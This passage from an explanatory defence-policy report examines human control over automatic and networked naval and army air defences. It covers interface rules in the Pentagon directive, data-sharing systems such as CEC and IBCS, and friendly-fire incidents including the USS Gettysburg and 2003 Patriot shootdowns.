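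The two sides disagree partly about what control means, and no experiment can establish whether a person ought to consider every target individually. But a navy could test their practical claims. To test the advance rules, it could run them for months in real traffic with the weapons disabled and count how often they would have allowed fire at something harmless. To test the supervisors, it could insert misleading tracks into exercises without warning them, then count both the wrong engagements they stopped in time and the correct ones they stopped by mistake.

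Testers could use about 100 misleading tracks to estimate the share that crews catch to within roughly 10 percentage points. If only one engagement in 1,000 were wrong, as in the earlier example, it would take about 100,000 engagements for 100 errors to occur naturally. Testers would have to plant errors more often, which might make crews more suspicious than they are in service, so the results would probably overstate how many errors crews normally catch.

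Such tests might show that advance rules rarely select harmless objects, but that supervisors rarely catch the mistake when it happens. Bode and Watts would then be right that the veto is largely nominal, but their critics would also be right that people still exercise control through the rules. This is the most plausible result for fast missiles because the crew has so little time. Against slow drones, a crew with several minutes and good displays should be able to supervise much more effectively.

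### What the directive requires of displays and controls

The Department of Defense directive sets three requirements for the interface between operators and autonomous or semi-autonomous weapons. They apply even to systems exempt from senior review.

The interface must be easy for trained operators to understand, for example by showing which actions they need to perform and which the system will perform itself. On a ship, it could clearly indicate that a gun will fire without further approval. The arrangement of information also matters. On the Vincennes, the correct altitude was available, but not on the screens the captain was using.

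The interface must also clearly show the crew whether a weapon is in automatic mode, in standby or out of action. Otherwise they may expect protection from a gun that cannot fire, or fail to realise that one is about to fire.

Finally, operators must have clear procedures for activating and deactivating the system's functions. A stop control is of little use if a sailor has to search menus for it or cannot tell whether it stops one engagement or disables the whole defence.

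The directive supports these duties with training requirements. The armed services must certify that operators can exercise appropriate judgment and periodically review whether operators and commanders understand what the system can and cannot do in realistic conditions, including when an enemy interferes. As written, these requirements address several of Hawley's criticisms.

But the directive sets no minimum time for a person to intervene and no minimum share of wrong engagements that a crew must be able to stop. A gun with a clear display and a well-marked stop button could still open fire six seconds after detecting its target.

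## How does networked defence work?

Networked defence lets one platform's sensors, software or weapons help protect another. Its main benefit for a ship is more time to decide how to respond. A radar on an aircraft can detect a low-flying missile long before it comes over the ship's horizon, so the crew may have minutes instead of seconds.

Platforms can share information to four degrees:

| What the platforms share | Who decides to fire | Where a person can stop the shot | Status in US forces |
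|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings and track reports | The firing ship | On the firing ship | In service |
| Radar measurements, which each ship merges into one track | The firing ship | On the firing ship | In service |
| Measurements good enough to guide another ship's missile | Usually the firing ship | On the firing ship before launch, then on whichever ship controls the missile | Live tests in 1994, now part of the system in service |
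| Advice or orders on which ship should fire | The firing ship's crew, or software that they can overrule | On the firing ship | Advice planned in the 1990s, full automation a concept in 2005 |

### How much time a distant radar adds

The horizon formula used earlier for a ship also works for an aircraft. For a radar at 6,000 metres and a missile at 5 metres, it gives:

*d* ≈ 4.12 × (√6,000 + √5) ≈ 330 km

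The table compares this with the ship's own radar, assuming the aircraft is flying near the ship. The last two rows also assume six seconds of machine time and an interception 5 km from the ship, as in the earlier example.

| | Ship's radar at 20 m | Airborne radar at 6,000 m |
|---|---|---|
| Greatest detection distance | 28 km | 330 km |
| Slower missile (300 m/s), time to impact | 92 seconds | About 18 minutes |
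| Faster missile (900 m/s), time to impact | 31 seconds | About 6 minutes |
| Left for the crew, slower missile | 64 seconds | Nearly 18 minutes |
| Left for the crew, faster missile | 14 seconds | Nearly 6 minutes |

These are upper limits. The radar must still be powerful enough to detect a small missile at that distance and pick it out from reflections off the sea. An attacker may also fire from much closer. The Iraqi jet that attacked USS Stark fired from about 12 miles away, so an airborne radar could have warned the crew about the jet but would have added little or no warning of the missiles.

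Against a single missile fired from far away, networking can give the crew enough time to make a real decision. They could try the radio, check flight plans or send a fighter to look. The extra time helps only if they use it to learn something new. The crew of USS Vincennes had seven minutes and still mistook an airliner for a fighter. Waiting is also risky, because a ship that holds fire until the last moment has no time for a second shot if the first one misses.

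A saturation attack uses up the extra time quickly. If an officer needs 30 seconds to check each missile, six minutes is enough for 11 of the faster ones, whereas the ship's own radar would not leave enough time for even one. But checking 20 such missiles arriving together would take ten minutes. Several officers could divide the work, but an attacker can send more missiles or fire them from closer. Networking therefore lets people check each missile in larger attacks than they otherwise could, but the largest attacks still require automatic fire.

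### Track reports over a data link

The simplest form of sharing uses a tactical data link, a radio network that connects military computers. Link 16 is the main NATO standard. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Data Network Operations* (2014), a US military manual, these links carry processed track reports in near-real time, not the radar detections used to produce them.

To save radio capacity, only one unit normally reports each object. As Bath (2002) explains in *Trade-Offs in Sensor Networking*, the units work out which of them has the best track, and that unit transmits it. Every other unit can then use either that track or its own.

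The drawback is that reports can be old by the time a ship uses them. If a radar measures a target every two seconds but the link sends an update only every 12, the receiving ship may have to predict the target's movement up to 14 seconds ahead. In Bath's calculations for manoeuvring targets, this makes the uncertainty about the target's position three to five times as large as with a two-second delay. Lost messages increase this uncertainty. Bath put the acceptable loss at 0.1 to 1 per cent, and noted that many military networks of the time were less reliable than that.

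Such a report can warn a crew and show them where to search with their radar, but it is often too old or inaccurate to guide an interceptor, so the receiving ship usually has to find the target with its own radar before firing. Its crew decide whether to fire and can stop the shot just as they could without the network.

People also manage the shared picture. Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff manual, a joint track data coordinator identifies conflicting tracks and helps units resolve them. This works when an airliner has two labels, but there is unlikely to be time for it when a missile is 31 seconds away.

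### One track from many radars

The US Navy's Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC) shares the radar measurements themselves. *The Cooperative Engagement Capability* (1995), by its developers at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, describes how each ship sends the distance, bearing and elevation that its radars measure, along with any IFF replies. Every ship combines all the measurements into its own composite track, giving more weight to the more accurate radars. Because the ships run the same calculations on the same data, they should get the same picture. If jamming or a coastal mountain blocks one ship's radar, it can keep tracking the target using data from the others.

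The ships exchange data through narrow radio beams that connect two units at a time. Atomic clocks keep the units synchronised to within microseconds, so each can work out independently when to send and where to point its antenna. If a connection fails, the network reroutes data automatically.

Two radars are particularly useful against a target that turns. In *T* seconds, an unexpected acceleration *a* moves the target away from its predicted position by:

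*error* = ½*aT*²

If two radars each measure the target every two seconds and alternate, the gap between measurements falls from two seconds to one. The error caused by a turn then falls to a quarter, from about 39 metres to 10 if the target turns at twice the acceleration of gravity. Sharing finished tracks brings less benefit, because each radar's track is still built from measurements two seconds apart. It can also take more radio capacity. Bath counts six numbers for a measurement and its likely errors, but 33 for a track with a full description of its errors.

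Radars in different places can also correct each other's weaknesses. A modern radar can measure distance to within about 6 metres, but it measures direction much less precisely. At 50 km, an error of a tenth of a degree is about 87 metres. A second radar viewing the target from the side can measure accurately in the direction where the first is imprecise. Bath estimates that this can reduce the uncertainty by a factor of ten or more.

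A precise shared track also helps a ship find the target with its own radar. A radar normally needs several detections before it starts a track, because a single one may be a false alarm. With CEC, it can concentrate its energy on the target's reported position and may acquire the target in a single look. But false tracks also spread through the network. If ten ships each produced one false track an hour, every ship could end up with ten an hour, so CEC needs stricter filtering than a ship operating alone.

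Each ship's crew still decide whether to fire, but people elsewhere may influence what they see. One designated ship can set identification rules for the whole network, based on IFF replies, speed and position relative to borders and air lanes. A crew may therefore fire at a track labelled "hostile" under rules entered on another ship. Operators can check which sensors contributed to a track and which rules apply, but CEC normally works automatically and does not require them to.

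CEC also gives an object the same track number on every ship. This could reduce the kind of confusion over track numbers that may have misled the captain of the Vincennes.

The Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC) has been in service for decades. Grant (2002) reports in *Sensor Netting with Integrated Fire Control* that Navy testers judged the shipboard version operationally effective and suitable after trials in 2001. In one trial, a network of 11 units maintained 800 to 1,000 tracks during a four-hour stress test. By 2018, more than 140 ships, aircraft and Marine Corps ground units had CEC, according to an introduction to the reprint of Bath's article. The Department of Defense's *Selected Acquisition Report (SAR) Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC)* (2022) gives a planned total of 366 units, including 30 for development, and lists versions for Australia and Japan.

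Despite long service, both Aegis and CEC still had performance issues in March 2025. DOT&E's *Aegis Modernization Program* reports that these were revealed in exercises in which USS Chosin and USS Mustin tracked targets over a CEC network. The public summary does not describe the issues.

### How computers match tracks

Two ships rarely place the same aircraft at exactly the same point, so their computers have to determine whether two reports describe one object or two. Radar detections look much alike whatever caused them, so the result depends mostly on position. In the method Bath describes, the computer surrounds each new measurement and each predicted track with a region that should contain the true position 99 per cent of the time. If the two regions overlap, the measurement may belong to the track.

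A simplified test along one line is:

|*x*₁ − *x*₂| ≤ 2.6 × √(*σ*₁² + *σ*₂²)

Here *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the reported positions, and *σ*₁ and *σ*₂ are their typical errors. If those errors are 100 and 150 metres, the limit is about 470 metres, so reports 400 metres apart count as a possible match and reports 600 metres apart do not.

Two jets flying 300 metres apart could therefore appear as one track. If a ship's equipment is misaligned, the opposite could happen and one aircraft could appear as two. An error of half a degree shifts the measured position of an object 100 km away by about 870 metres. CEC reduces this risk by comparing different ships' measurements and correcting the misalignment, a process the Navy calls gridlock.

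A stricter limit produces more duplicates, and a looser one causes more mix-ups between objects that are close together. Bath considers a swap between two tracks especially serious. If a friendly aircraft and a hostile one exchange tracks after the crew has identified them, a missile may fly towards the friendly aircraft while nobody fires at the hostile one. A duplicate does less harm, but it can lead crews to fire twice as many missiles as they need and lose confidence in the picture.

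More accurate tracks reduce both kinds of error. An early-warning aircraft's radar, for example, may update too slowly to follow several close targets reliably. Bath found that matching that radar's detections to a track that also includes measurements from a faster radar can make swaps at least ten times less likely. But if the network cannot correct the misalignment between radars, it may be safer for each radar to build its own tracks before the computers compare them.

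Connecting only some of the radars in an area can also make the picture on the ordinary data links less clear and consistent. Grant cites simulations in which major air defence radars outside the sensor network had this effect.

### Firing at a target that another platform tracks

With sufficiently accurate and recent data, a ship can fire at a target that its own radar has never detected. Young (2005), in *Future Integrated Fire Control*, a concept paper from the American company Northrop Grumman, describes several ways to divide the work:

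| Arrangement | Who tracks the target | Who decides to launch | Who controls the missile in flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch on remote | Another platform, then the firing ship | Firing ship | Firing ship |
| Engage on remote | Another platform for all or part of the engagement | Firing ship | Firing ship |
| Forward pass | Another platform after launch | Firing ship | Another platform takes over |
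| Remote fire | Another platform | Another platform | Either |

Whoever controls the missile can end the engagement, if the missile can be aborted. After a forward pass, the crew that fired might therefore have to ask another ship to abort. In remote fire, the crew might not even have decided to launch. Young argues that the crew should still be able to override orders to its own weapons, but if its radar cannot detect the target, it has little independent information for deciding whether to do so.

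The Navy first fired missiles in this way off Puerto Rico in June 1994. In the first test, one Aegis cruiser engaged a drone using only radar data from another cruiser, because the testers had kept the firing ship from contributing its own. The drone was an easy target because it flew at high altitude. Later tests added low-flying drones and heavy jamming. According to *The Cooperative Engagement Capability*, the missiles came close enough to destroy their targets in almost all cases. The laboratory that reported this had also conceived CEC and led the tests, so the 2001 verdict from the Navy's own testers is stronger evidence that the network was ready for service.

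Firing beyond the horizon is harder. The missiles in the 1994 tests needed a radar to illuminate the target as they approached, and a ship's radar cannot illuminate a target below the horizon. *Mountain Top* (1997) describes Navy and Army tests of beyond-the-horizon defence and a concept in which networked aircraft track and illuminate cruise missiles. Another solution is to give the interceptor its own radar.

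According to the Navy article *Cooperative Engagement Capability* (Kunstmann, 2025), CEC now gives the Navy integrated fire control and longer intercept ranges. The article does not report how often crews have used another platform's data to fire in combat.

### Army air defence and armoured vehicles

The US Army's Integrated Battle Command System (IBCS) does a similar job on land, connecting radars and launchers so that a battery can use data from radars other than its own. Sherman (2025) reported in *IBCS coordinates cruise missile intercepts in key follow-on operational test* that soldiers used it in a test that October to intercept two manoeuvring cruise missiles. The Army described the conditions as "contested" in its own announcement, DVIDS's *U.S. Army Conducts Missile Flight Test with Integrated Battle Command System*.

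Northrop Grumman, which developed IBCS with the Army, announced the system's 34th consecutive successful flight test in July 2026. Its release, carried by WebWire as *Tested and Trusted*, described IBCS as fielded. This is a good record, but even if the tests were independent and realistic, 34 straight successes would still be consistent with a failure rate of about 8 per cent. The tests also provide little evidence of how the system would perform in a large attack if each involved only a few targets.

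The Army and Navy networks have worked together in tests. GPS Daily's *MDA Tech bridges gap between disparate sensors fire control systems* describes a trial at White Sands, New Mexico, that connected the Army's IBCS to the Navy's CEC and added data from two F-35 fighters and a Marine Corps radar.

Armoured vehicles have less to gain from networking. A rocket fired from close by arrives almost at once, so the vehicle under attack must rely on its own sensors. Trophy shares information in the simplest way, by alerting nearby vehicles, which can help their crews take cover. A shared warning might also help against a guided missile fired from 3 km away, which at 300 metres a second would take ten seconds to arrive.

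### Software that assigns weapons across a group

When several ships can engage the same missiles, someone or something has to decide which ship fires at which missile. Suppose that two ships each have time for one shot, with these chances of success:

| | Missile 1 | Missile 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ship A | 80% | 70% |
| Ship B | 70% | 20% |

If each ship chooses its own best shot, both fire at missile 1 and neither fires at missile 2. On average, 1.06 missiles get through. If ship A fires at missile 2 and ship B fires at missile 1, the average falls to 0.6, even though ship A gives up its best shot.

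The number of possible plans grows quickly with the number of ships and missiles. With five ships and ten missiles, there are almost 10 million ways to assign one ship to each missile. An officer can judge whether a track looks hostile, but could not check in time whether the software had found the best plan.

Young proposes that every ship run the same software on the same data, so that they all reach the same plan without waiting for orders from a central computer. The design would include manual, semi-automated and fully automated modes. In the fully automated mode, the software could give orders directly to weapons, but operators could still override it. Young's paper describes a future concept and does not report tests. CEC's developers had already planned a more modest version in the 1990s, in which the network would recommend engagements to each ship.

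The ships have to agree on the plan as well as calculate it. If a message fails to arrive, two ships may fire at the same missile, or each may leave it to the other. If each message has a 1 per cent chance of being lost, a report from one ship in a group of ten has only about a 91 per cent chance of reaching all nine others the first time. Young's concept therefore has ships confirm their commitments to each other before acting, which makes mistakes less likely but takes time.

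The 2026 CSIS policy paper *Defining Autonomy* argues that software which selects targets and directs weapons should itself count as an autonomous weapon system. Its main examples are networks for drones, such as Ukraine's Delta, which combines sensor data and helps to coordinate drones from many manufacturers. CSIS expects such software eventually to make decisions throughout the sequence from detection to attack, so its argument is partly about systems that do not yet exist.

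For ship defence, the argument is strongest if the software selects a missile as a target and orders another ship to fire without human approval. It is weaker if the software only recommends which ship should engage a missile that an officer has selected, because a person still chooses the target.

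## Does networking make mistaken engagements more likely?

A network can make mistaken engagements rarer, because another crew may have information that the firing ship lacks. An early-warning aircraft, for example, may have followed a friendly jet since take-off or received an IFF reply that never reached the ship. But a network can also make mistakes more common, because one platform's error can spread to the others and crews may rely on a link without realising that it has failed. A network that lets a ship fire farther also puts more friendly aircraft within its reach.

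### How much a second identification adds

Suppose two ships each mistake a friendly aircraft for a missile 1 per cent of the time, and they fire only if both identify it as a missile. If their errors are independent, both will mistake the same friendly aircraft for a missile once in 10,000 aircraft.

In practice, errors often have a common cause. The two ships may run the same faulty software, or the aircraft's transponder may be broken, so that neither ship receives a reply. A simple model assumes that a share *β* of each ship's errors comes from causes that mislead both ships, and that the rest are independent. If each ship is wrong with probability *p*, the probability that both are wrong is:

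*P* = *βp* + ((1 − *β*)*p*)²

If 10 per cent of errors have a common cause, both ships will be wrong about 0.11 per cent of the time (0.1 per cent from the common cause plus 0.008 per cent from independent errors). That is eleven times the figure if all errors were independent. A third ship would hardly help, because the common cause would still mislead all three 0.1 per cent of the time. If the second ship adopts the first ship's identification, the figure is 1 per cent, the same as for one ship alone.

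| How the second ship identifies the aircraft | Both ships wrong | Chance that the second ship repeats the first ship's mistake | Effect of its agreement on the odds that the object is a missile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0.01% | 1% | Multiplies them by about 100 |
| With 10% of errors from a common cause | 0.11% | 11% | Multiplies them by about 9 |
| By copying the first ship | 1% | 100% | None |

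The last column assumes that the ships recognise nearly every real missile. A crew may feel equally reassured by a second ship's agreement in all three cases, although in the last one the agreement adds no evidence.

The risk of a mistaken engagement also depends on the rule for firing. If either ship may fire on its own identification, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one fires at the friendly aircraft is about 2 per cent, twice the figure for a single ship. Requiring both ships to agree reduces the risk to friendly aircraft but increases the risk to the ships. If each ship independently fails to recognise 1 per cent of real missiles, the pair will hold fire against about 2 per cent of them.

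Longer reach increases the number of possible mistakes. Doubling a ship's engagement range quadruples the area it covers. If friendly aircraft are spread evenly, the ship has four times as many within range, so its error rate per aircraft must fall to a quarter to keep the number of mistakes the same. An independent second identification would easily achieve that, as would one that shared 10 per cent of its errors with the first, but a copy of the first identification would not.

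### USS Gettysburg

On 22 December 2024, local time, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18 Super Hornet that was returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea, and narrowly missed a second. The cruiser was coordinating air defence for the carrier and its escorts. The two aviators in the first jet ejected and survived.

Air Force Times drew on the Navy's 152-page investigation for a detailed account of the evening. The times appear to be in GMT, which was still 21 December:

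| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| About 5 p.m. | The carrier launches strikes on Houthi targets in Yemen |
| About 6 to 9 p.m. | Link 16, the data link between the ships and aircraft, is down |
| Later in the evening | The Houthis respond sooner than expected, and some strike jets switch to defending the ships |
| Before 11.25 p.m. | The Gettysburg's crew believe that all friendly aircraft have landed, and two returning jets appear as "unknown" |
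| 11.25 to 11.26 p.m. | The Gettysburg fires one missile at each jet |
| The next few minutes | The battle watch captain gives no order to cease fire for almost five minutes |

The second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind its target, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The ship also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

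The long Link 16 outage ended more than two hours before the ship fired, so it cannot fully explain the mistake. But the link had worked poorly for weeks, and the investigation also lists a problem with the messages that friendly units use to report their position and identity. Those messages are one of the best ways for a ship to recognise a friendly jet.

The IFF equipment sometimes showed old replies, failed to display replies in the newest encrypted mode, or produced false spiral-shaped tracks. Sailors also described IFF "not correlating with CEC", the Navy's network for merging radar measurements. When that happens, an aircraft can answer an IFF query correctly and still appear unidentified, because the computer does not attach the reply to the aircraft's track. According to an account of the investigation cited in Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18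 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025), the ship's identification systems broke down 11 times a day on average.

Other possible checks were weak that night. The ship had reduced its main radar's coverage so that a helicopter could land, and the early-warning aircraft overhead had radar trouble. A new team had just taken over in the combat information center, and The Washington Times (2025) reported that the team did not know about the IFF malfunction.

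That gap in their knowledge changed what a missing reply meant. Suppose that missiles never answer an IFF query and that friendly aircraft fail to answer 1 per cent of the time when the equipment works. A missing reply then multiplies the odds that the object is a missile by 100. If a fault hides half of all friendly replies, a missing reply only doubles those odds. A crew that wrongly believes the equipment is working will therefore overestimate how strongly a missing reply points to a missile.

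The captain decided to fire. The investigators concluded that his decision was wrong given all the information available to him, and that his team could not help him regain his grasp of the situation. They found "multiple data points" that should have shown that the jets were friendly. No published account cites automatic fire as a cause.

The crew had also had little practice with the rest of the group. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that the Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group, and that a shortage of refuelling ships had cut a planned ten-day group exercise to two days. The cruiser's crew took no part in planning that night's strikes, and members of its watch team did not understand when or how the jets would return.

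U.S. Fleet Forces Command's public summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), lists three contributing factors, all human or organisational. One is a lack of "forceful backup", meaning that sailors did not challenge a mistake firmly enough. The summary does not mention faulty equipment. But Navy officials told TWZ and other reporters that the IFF interoperability problem affected ships across the fleet, and that the service had spent more than $55 million since the incident to correct deficiencies in Aegis. A purely human explanation is therefore hard to accept. The IFF problem is also a possible common cause of error, since a second Aegis ship might have failed to recognise the jets for the same reason.

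The network did carry some correct information. At 11.25 p.m. a military lawyer with the strike group saw friendly markings on a track that had been labelled a missile, and someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." A correction has to reach the firing ship quickly, because an interceptor averaging 900 metres a second covers 30 km in about 33 seconds. The second jet was about a minute behind the first, so an immediate cease-fire order might have prevented the second shot.

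The network did not prevent the mistake, and probably contributed to it by working poorly with the IFF equipment. The published accounts do not show that another ship sent the Gettysburg a false identification.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

US Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq, killing three aviators. The battery in the first case had almost no network connection. In the second case, shared reports made a mistake more convincing.

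On 22 March a Patriot destroyed a British Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait. The Patriot's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the crew fired in what they believed was self-defence. The Ministry of Defence's inquiry report, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), found that the software's criteria for such missiles were too broad. Engineers had based them on weapons from around the world instead of those Iraq was known to have, and the Tornado matched them as it began to descend.

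The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. Its crew could reach their headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, and they had no data link to show them the wider air picture. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The inquiry judged that a better picture would probably have helped them recognise the aircraft as friendly.

IFF failed as well. The battery's equipment for encrypted queries was working, but the Tornado did not answer, most likely because its transponder had lost power without any warning to the crew. The battery also lacked the codes for a simpler, unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used. The inquiry counted the missing codes as a contributory factor and suggested that the battery's poor communications might have made them harder to obtain. But if the power failure disabled the whole transponder, both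 modes would have failed together and the codes would have made no difference.

On 2 April, near Karbala in central Iraq, Patriots shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports that one battery identified the jet as an Iraqi missile and told a command center, which also labelled it a missile. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front, made the same mistake and concluded that it was itself the target. The matching reports made the operators "increasingly confident", and the command center ordered the launch of two missiles.

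The three sites' identifications were not independent, though they seemed to confirm each other. The two batteries used the same type of equipment, and the command center relied at least partly on their reports. Under the earlier assumptions, the second battery's agreement would have been strong evidence only if its errors had different causes from the first battery's. The published summary does not explain why either battery mistook the jet for a missile, so readers cannot tell how far the two errors shared a cause.

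It is also unclear whether a person gave the final order to fire. NBC News Clone's *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, a rewritten news report, quotes the investigation as finding that the command center ordered the battery "to launch status" and that soldiers violated the procedures for this step. Preparing a launcher is different from ordering a shot, particularly if the system is in automatic mode.

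The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, judged the Patriot's defence against ballistic missiles in the war a substantial success. Patriots engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they were protecting, and probably stopped every one. But an error rate that sounds very low can be too high when nearly everything in the sky is friendly. Coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days. If the system misidentified only one sortie in 10,000 as a missile, it would produce about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones.

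The board found that the Patriot's operation was "largely automatic" and that crews were trained to trust the software. It considered this appropriate for heavy missile attacks but poorly suited to the 2003 war. Its finding is consistent with Hawley's research on Patriot operators. The board also criticised the lack of connections between the Patriot and other air defence systems, including the Navy's Aegis and the Air Force's early-warning aircraft. It said the communication links and the ability to match tracks from different sensors were "simply not there".

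The board recommended better connections, more human control and safe corridors for returning aircraft. The British commander who reviewed the Tornado inquiry wanted every aircraft to complete an IFF check with a control authority after take-off, and wanted a cockpit warning for every kind of transponder failure. Corridors and cockpit warnings are useful partly because they can work even when the air defence network fails.

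### Faults between the network and the ship

Several problems have appeared where a network connects to a ship's own software. Route Fifty's *Bringing high tech to the seas proves a tough challenge* (1998) reported that such problems aboard the cruisers USS Hue City and USS Vicksburg had forced the Navy to delay a decision on full production of CEC. Its source was an analyst at the General Accounting Office, which audited federal programmes for Congress. The article describes no mistaken engagement. By 2000 both cruisers were taking part in larger tests at sea, which the Navy considered successful.

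This case is evidence against networking because the ships' problems came from connecting systems that had to work together. It also supports testing, since the Navy found the problems before it put CEC into full production.

Similar faults appeared again later. DOT&E's *Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC)*, the test office's 2016 fiscal year entry, reports that under certain conditions some messages did not reach every unit in the network. Ships then had inconsistent pictures, which could affect their ability to aim weapons. For example, one crew might see an aircraft as friendly while another still sees it as unknown.

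The test office also found integration problems in December 2015, when a ship with an older version of Aegis provided tracks to support another ship. Mixed versions are hard to avoid in a large fleet because ships receive upgrades at different times. Each upgrade can create new faults between ships that previously worked well together, so testers have to check every pair of different versions. There are ten pairs with five versions in service and 45 with ten.

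### Friendly aircraft outside the network

A shared picture helps prevent mistaken engagements only if it includes the friendly aircraft. In late February 2024 the German frigate Hessen fired two missiles at an American MQ-9 Reaper drone over the Red Sea, and both missed. Overt Defense's *German Frigate Hessen Shoots Down Two Houthi Drones In Red Sea* (2024) reports that the drone's IFF transponder was off. A German navy spokesperson told Task & Purpose that the ship had detected the drone on radar but could not identify it (*German warship accidentally fires at U.S. drone over Red Sea*, 2024).

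According to DefenseMirror's *Guided Missiles Fired from German Frigate Miss U.S. MQ-9 Reaper Drone* (2024), the drone was on an American counter-terrorism mission separate from the coalition's operations against the Houthis. The public accounts do not describe the frigate's data links, but any picture its crew shared with allies apparently did not identify the drone as friendly. More radars would have given the crew a better track of the drone, but none would have received a reply from its silent transponder.

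DW's *Red Sea crisis* (2024) reports that Germany's navy chief praised the crew for a "textbook" engagement. The crew may have followed their procedures correctly, but doing so did not protect the drone, which survived because the missiles had technical problems.

The war with Iran has produced two further cases, but officials have not yet published a full explanation of either. US Central Command announced in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (CENTCOM, 2026) that Kuwaiti air defences had mistakenly shot down three American F-15E fighters on 1 March, US time. All six aviators survived. In September, Valduga reported in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (2026) that Congressional Research Service data also listed the jets as friendly-fire losses.

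Those statements establish what happened to the jets but not why. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* cites unnamed people who suspected at least one Kuwaiti fighter jet of shooting them down, and The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) relays a similar report from the Wall Street Journal. If these reports are right, a pilot may have fired the missiles, and the incident would reveal little about automatic ground or ship defences, though it could still reveal a failure to share information between allies.

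An American aircraft brought down a US F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December, according to a preliminary finding reported in CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz* (2026). The pilot ejected and was in good condition. Toropin (2026), in *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*, reported that a full investigation was still under way. The military attributes the loss to "incorrect targeting", the Pentagon's new term for friendly fire. That term does not specify whether a data link, a sensor or a person was at fault, so the loss is not yet evidence for or against networking.

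### Intrusion and false data

No account of these incidents attributes them to a cyberattack, but an intruder could deliberately create a common-cause error through a network. A ship could fall back on its own sensors if the intruder only blocked a link, but if the intruder changed a track without anyone noticing, every crew that trusted that track could make the same mistake.

The risk of intrusion also grows with the number of connected platforms. Suppose that any of ten platforms could pass false tracks to the rest, and that an intruder had an independent 1 per cent chance of getting into each platform's systems. The chance of at least one intrusion would be about 10 per cent. Designers can reduce this risk by limiting what each platform may change and checking shared tracks against independent sensors.

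In its fiscal year 2014 report, DOT&E found "significant problems" in cybersecurity tests of one version of Aegis and warned that they could pose a significant risk to a deployment planned for the following year. The details are classified, so the public cannot tell whether an intruder could have altered tracks or affected weapons.

Cyber testing has also lagged behind deployment. Hurricane Florence postponed the first cyber tests of another Aegis version in September 2018, and DOT&E warned that the Navy might deploy it without any. For a more recent version, DOT&E published an early assessment of combat performance in March 2025 but left the cyber assessment for the 2026 fiscal year. Crews may therefore have to rely on shared data before testers have examined how well the system resists an attack, although a delayed test doesn't show that the software is insecure.

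### Which kinds of sharing reduce mistakes

Networking probably reduces mistaken engagements when it adds an independent observation, and makes them more likely when it replaces one. The effect therefore varies with what the platforms share:

| What the platforms share | Likely effect on mistaken engagements | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings and track reports | Fewer, if the receiving crew still identify the object themselves | They have more time and a wider picture, which the Tornado inquiry thought would probably have helped |
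| Radar measurements merged into one track | Fewer errors of position, with a mixed effect on identity | A more accurate track is useful, but IFF replies must attach to it correctly |
| Data for guiding another ship's missile | Probably more, unless a separate source confirms the identity | The firing ship may be unable to check the target with its own sensors |
| Identities, or orders to fire | More, if crews treat a repeated label as confirmation | Matching reports reinforced the mistake that killed Lieutenant White |

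The evidence that networking helps prevent mistaken engagements is strongest for shared warnings and track reports. An isolated Patriot battery made a mistake that a wider picture might have prevented, and neither that battery nor the Hessen had the information it needed to recognise a friendly aircraft. The Gettysburg case supports a more cautious judgement about merged tracks. CEC can combine IFF replies from several ships, which should help identify friendly aircraft, but this benefit is lost if the software fails to connect a reply to the right track.

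The judgement on remote firing rests mostly on reasoning, because none of these incidents involved a ship firing at a target it could not detect itself. A well-placed aircraft might identify a distant target better than the firing ship could. The risk of a mistaken engagement is lower if the aircraft uses a different method of identification, such as a camera, than if both platforms depend on the same IFF reply.

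Shared identities and orders need the most care. A crew should be able to see whether three "hostile" labels come from three sensors or from one label that two ships have copied. It also needs to know when a link or IFF system has failed, since the Gettysburg's crew wrongly believed that both were working.

These cases cannot show whether networks prevent more mistakes than they cause. As with automatic guns, the public record does not include how many friendly aircraft came within range, or how often shared data led a crew to hold fire.

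Navies could learn more from their own recordings. For each friendly aircraft that a ship first labelled unknown or hostile, analysts could check whether shared data corrected the label, left it unchanged or made it worse. They could then replay the same events without the shared data and compare how often the crew or software would have fired.

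## Which systems skip the Pentagon's senior review, and is that justified?

The US military can usually field automatic defences for crewed platforms without senior review, the approval that other autonomous weapons need from top Pentagon officials. From 2012 this exemption covered weapons aboard the platform they protected. In 2023 the Department of Defense extended it to networked defence, so a system that automatically fires one ship's weapons to protect another can now skip the review too. The exemption is easy to justify for a gun that defends its own ship, but much harder to justify for software that controls a whole group's weapons.

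### What the senior review involves

War on the Rocks describes the senior review as two rounds on top of the usual checks for all weapons. The first comes before formal development, which begins after a preliminary design review or, for the largest programmes, at a decision point called Milestone B. The second comes before fielding, which means making the weapon available for real operations, even if it is officially a prototype.

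Three officials have to approve the weapon each time. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both rounds. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them before development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment joins them before fielding. The Department of Defense directive lists what they must verify:

| Subject | Before development | Before fielding |
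|---|---|---|
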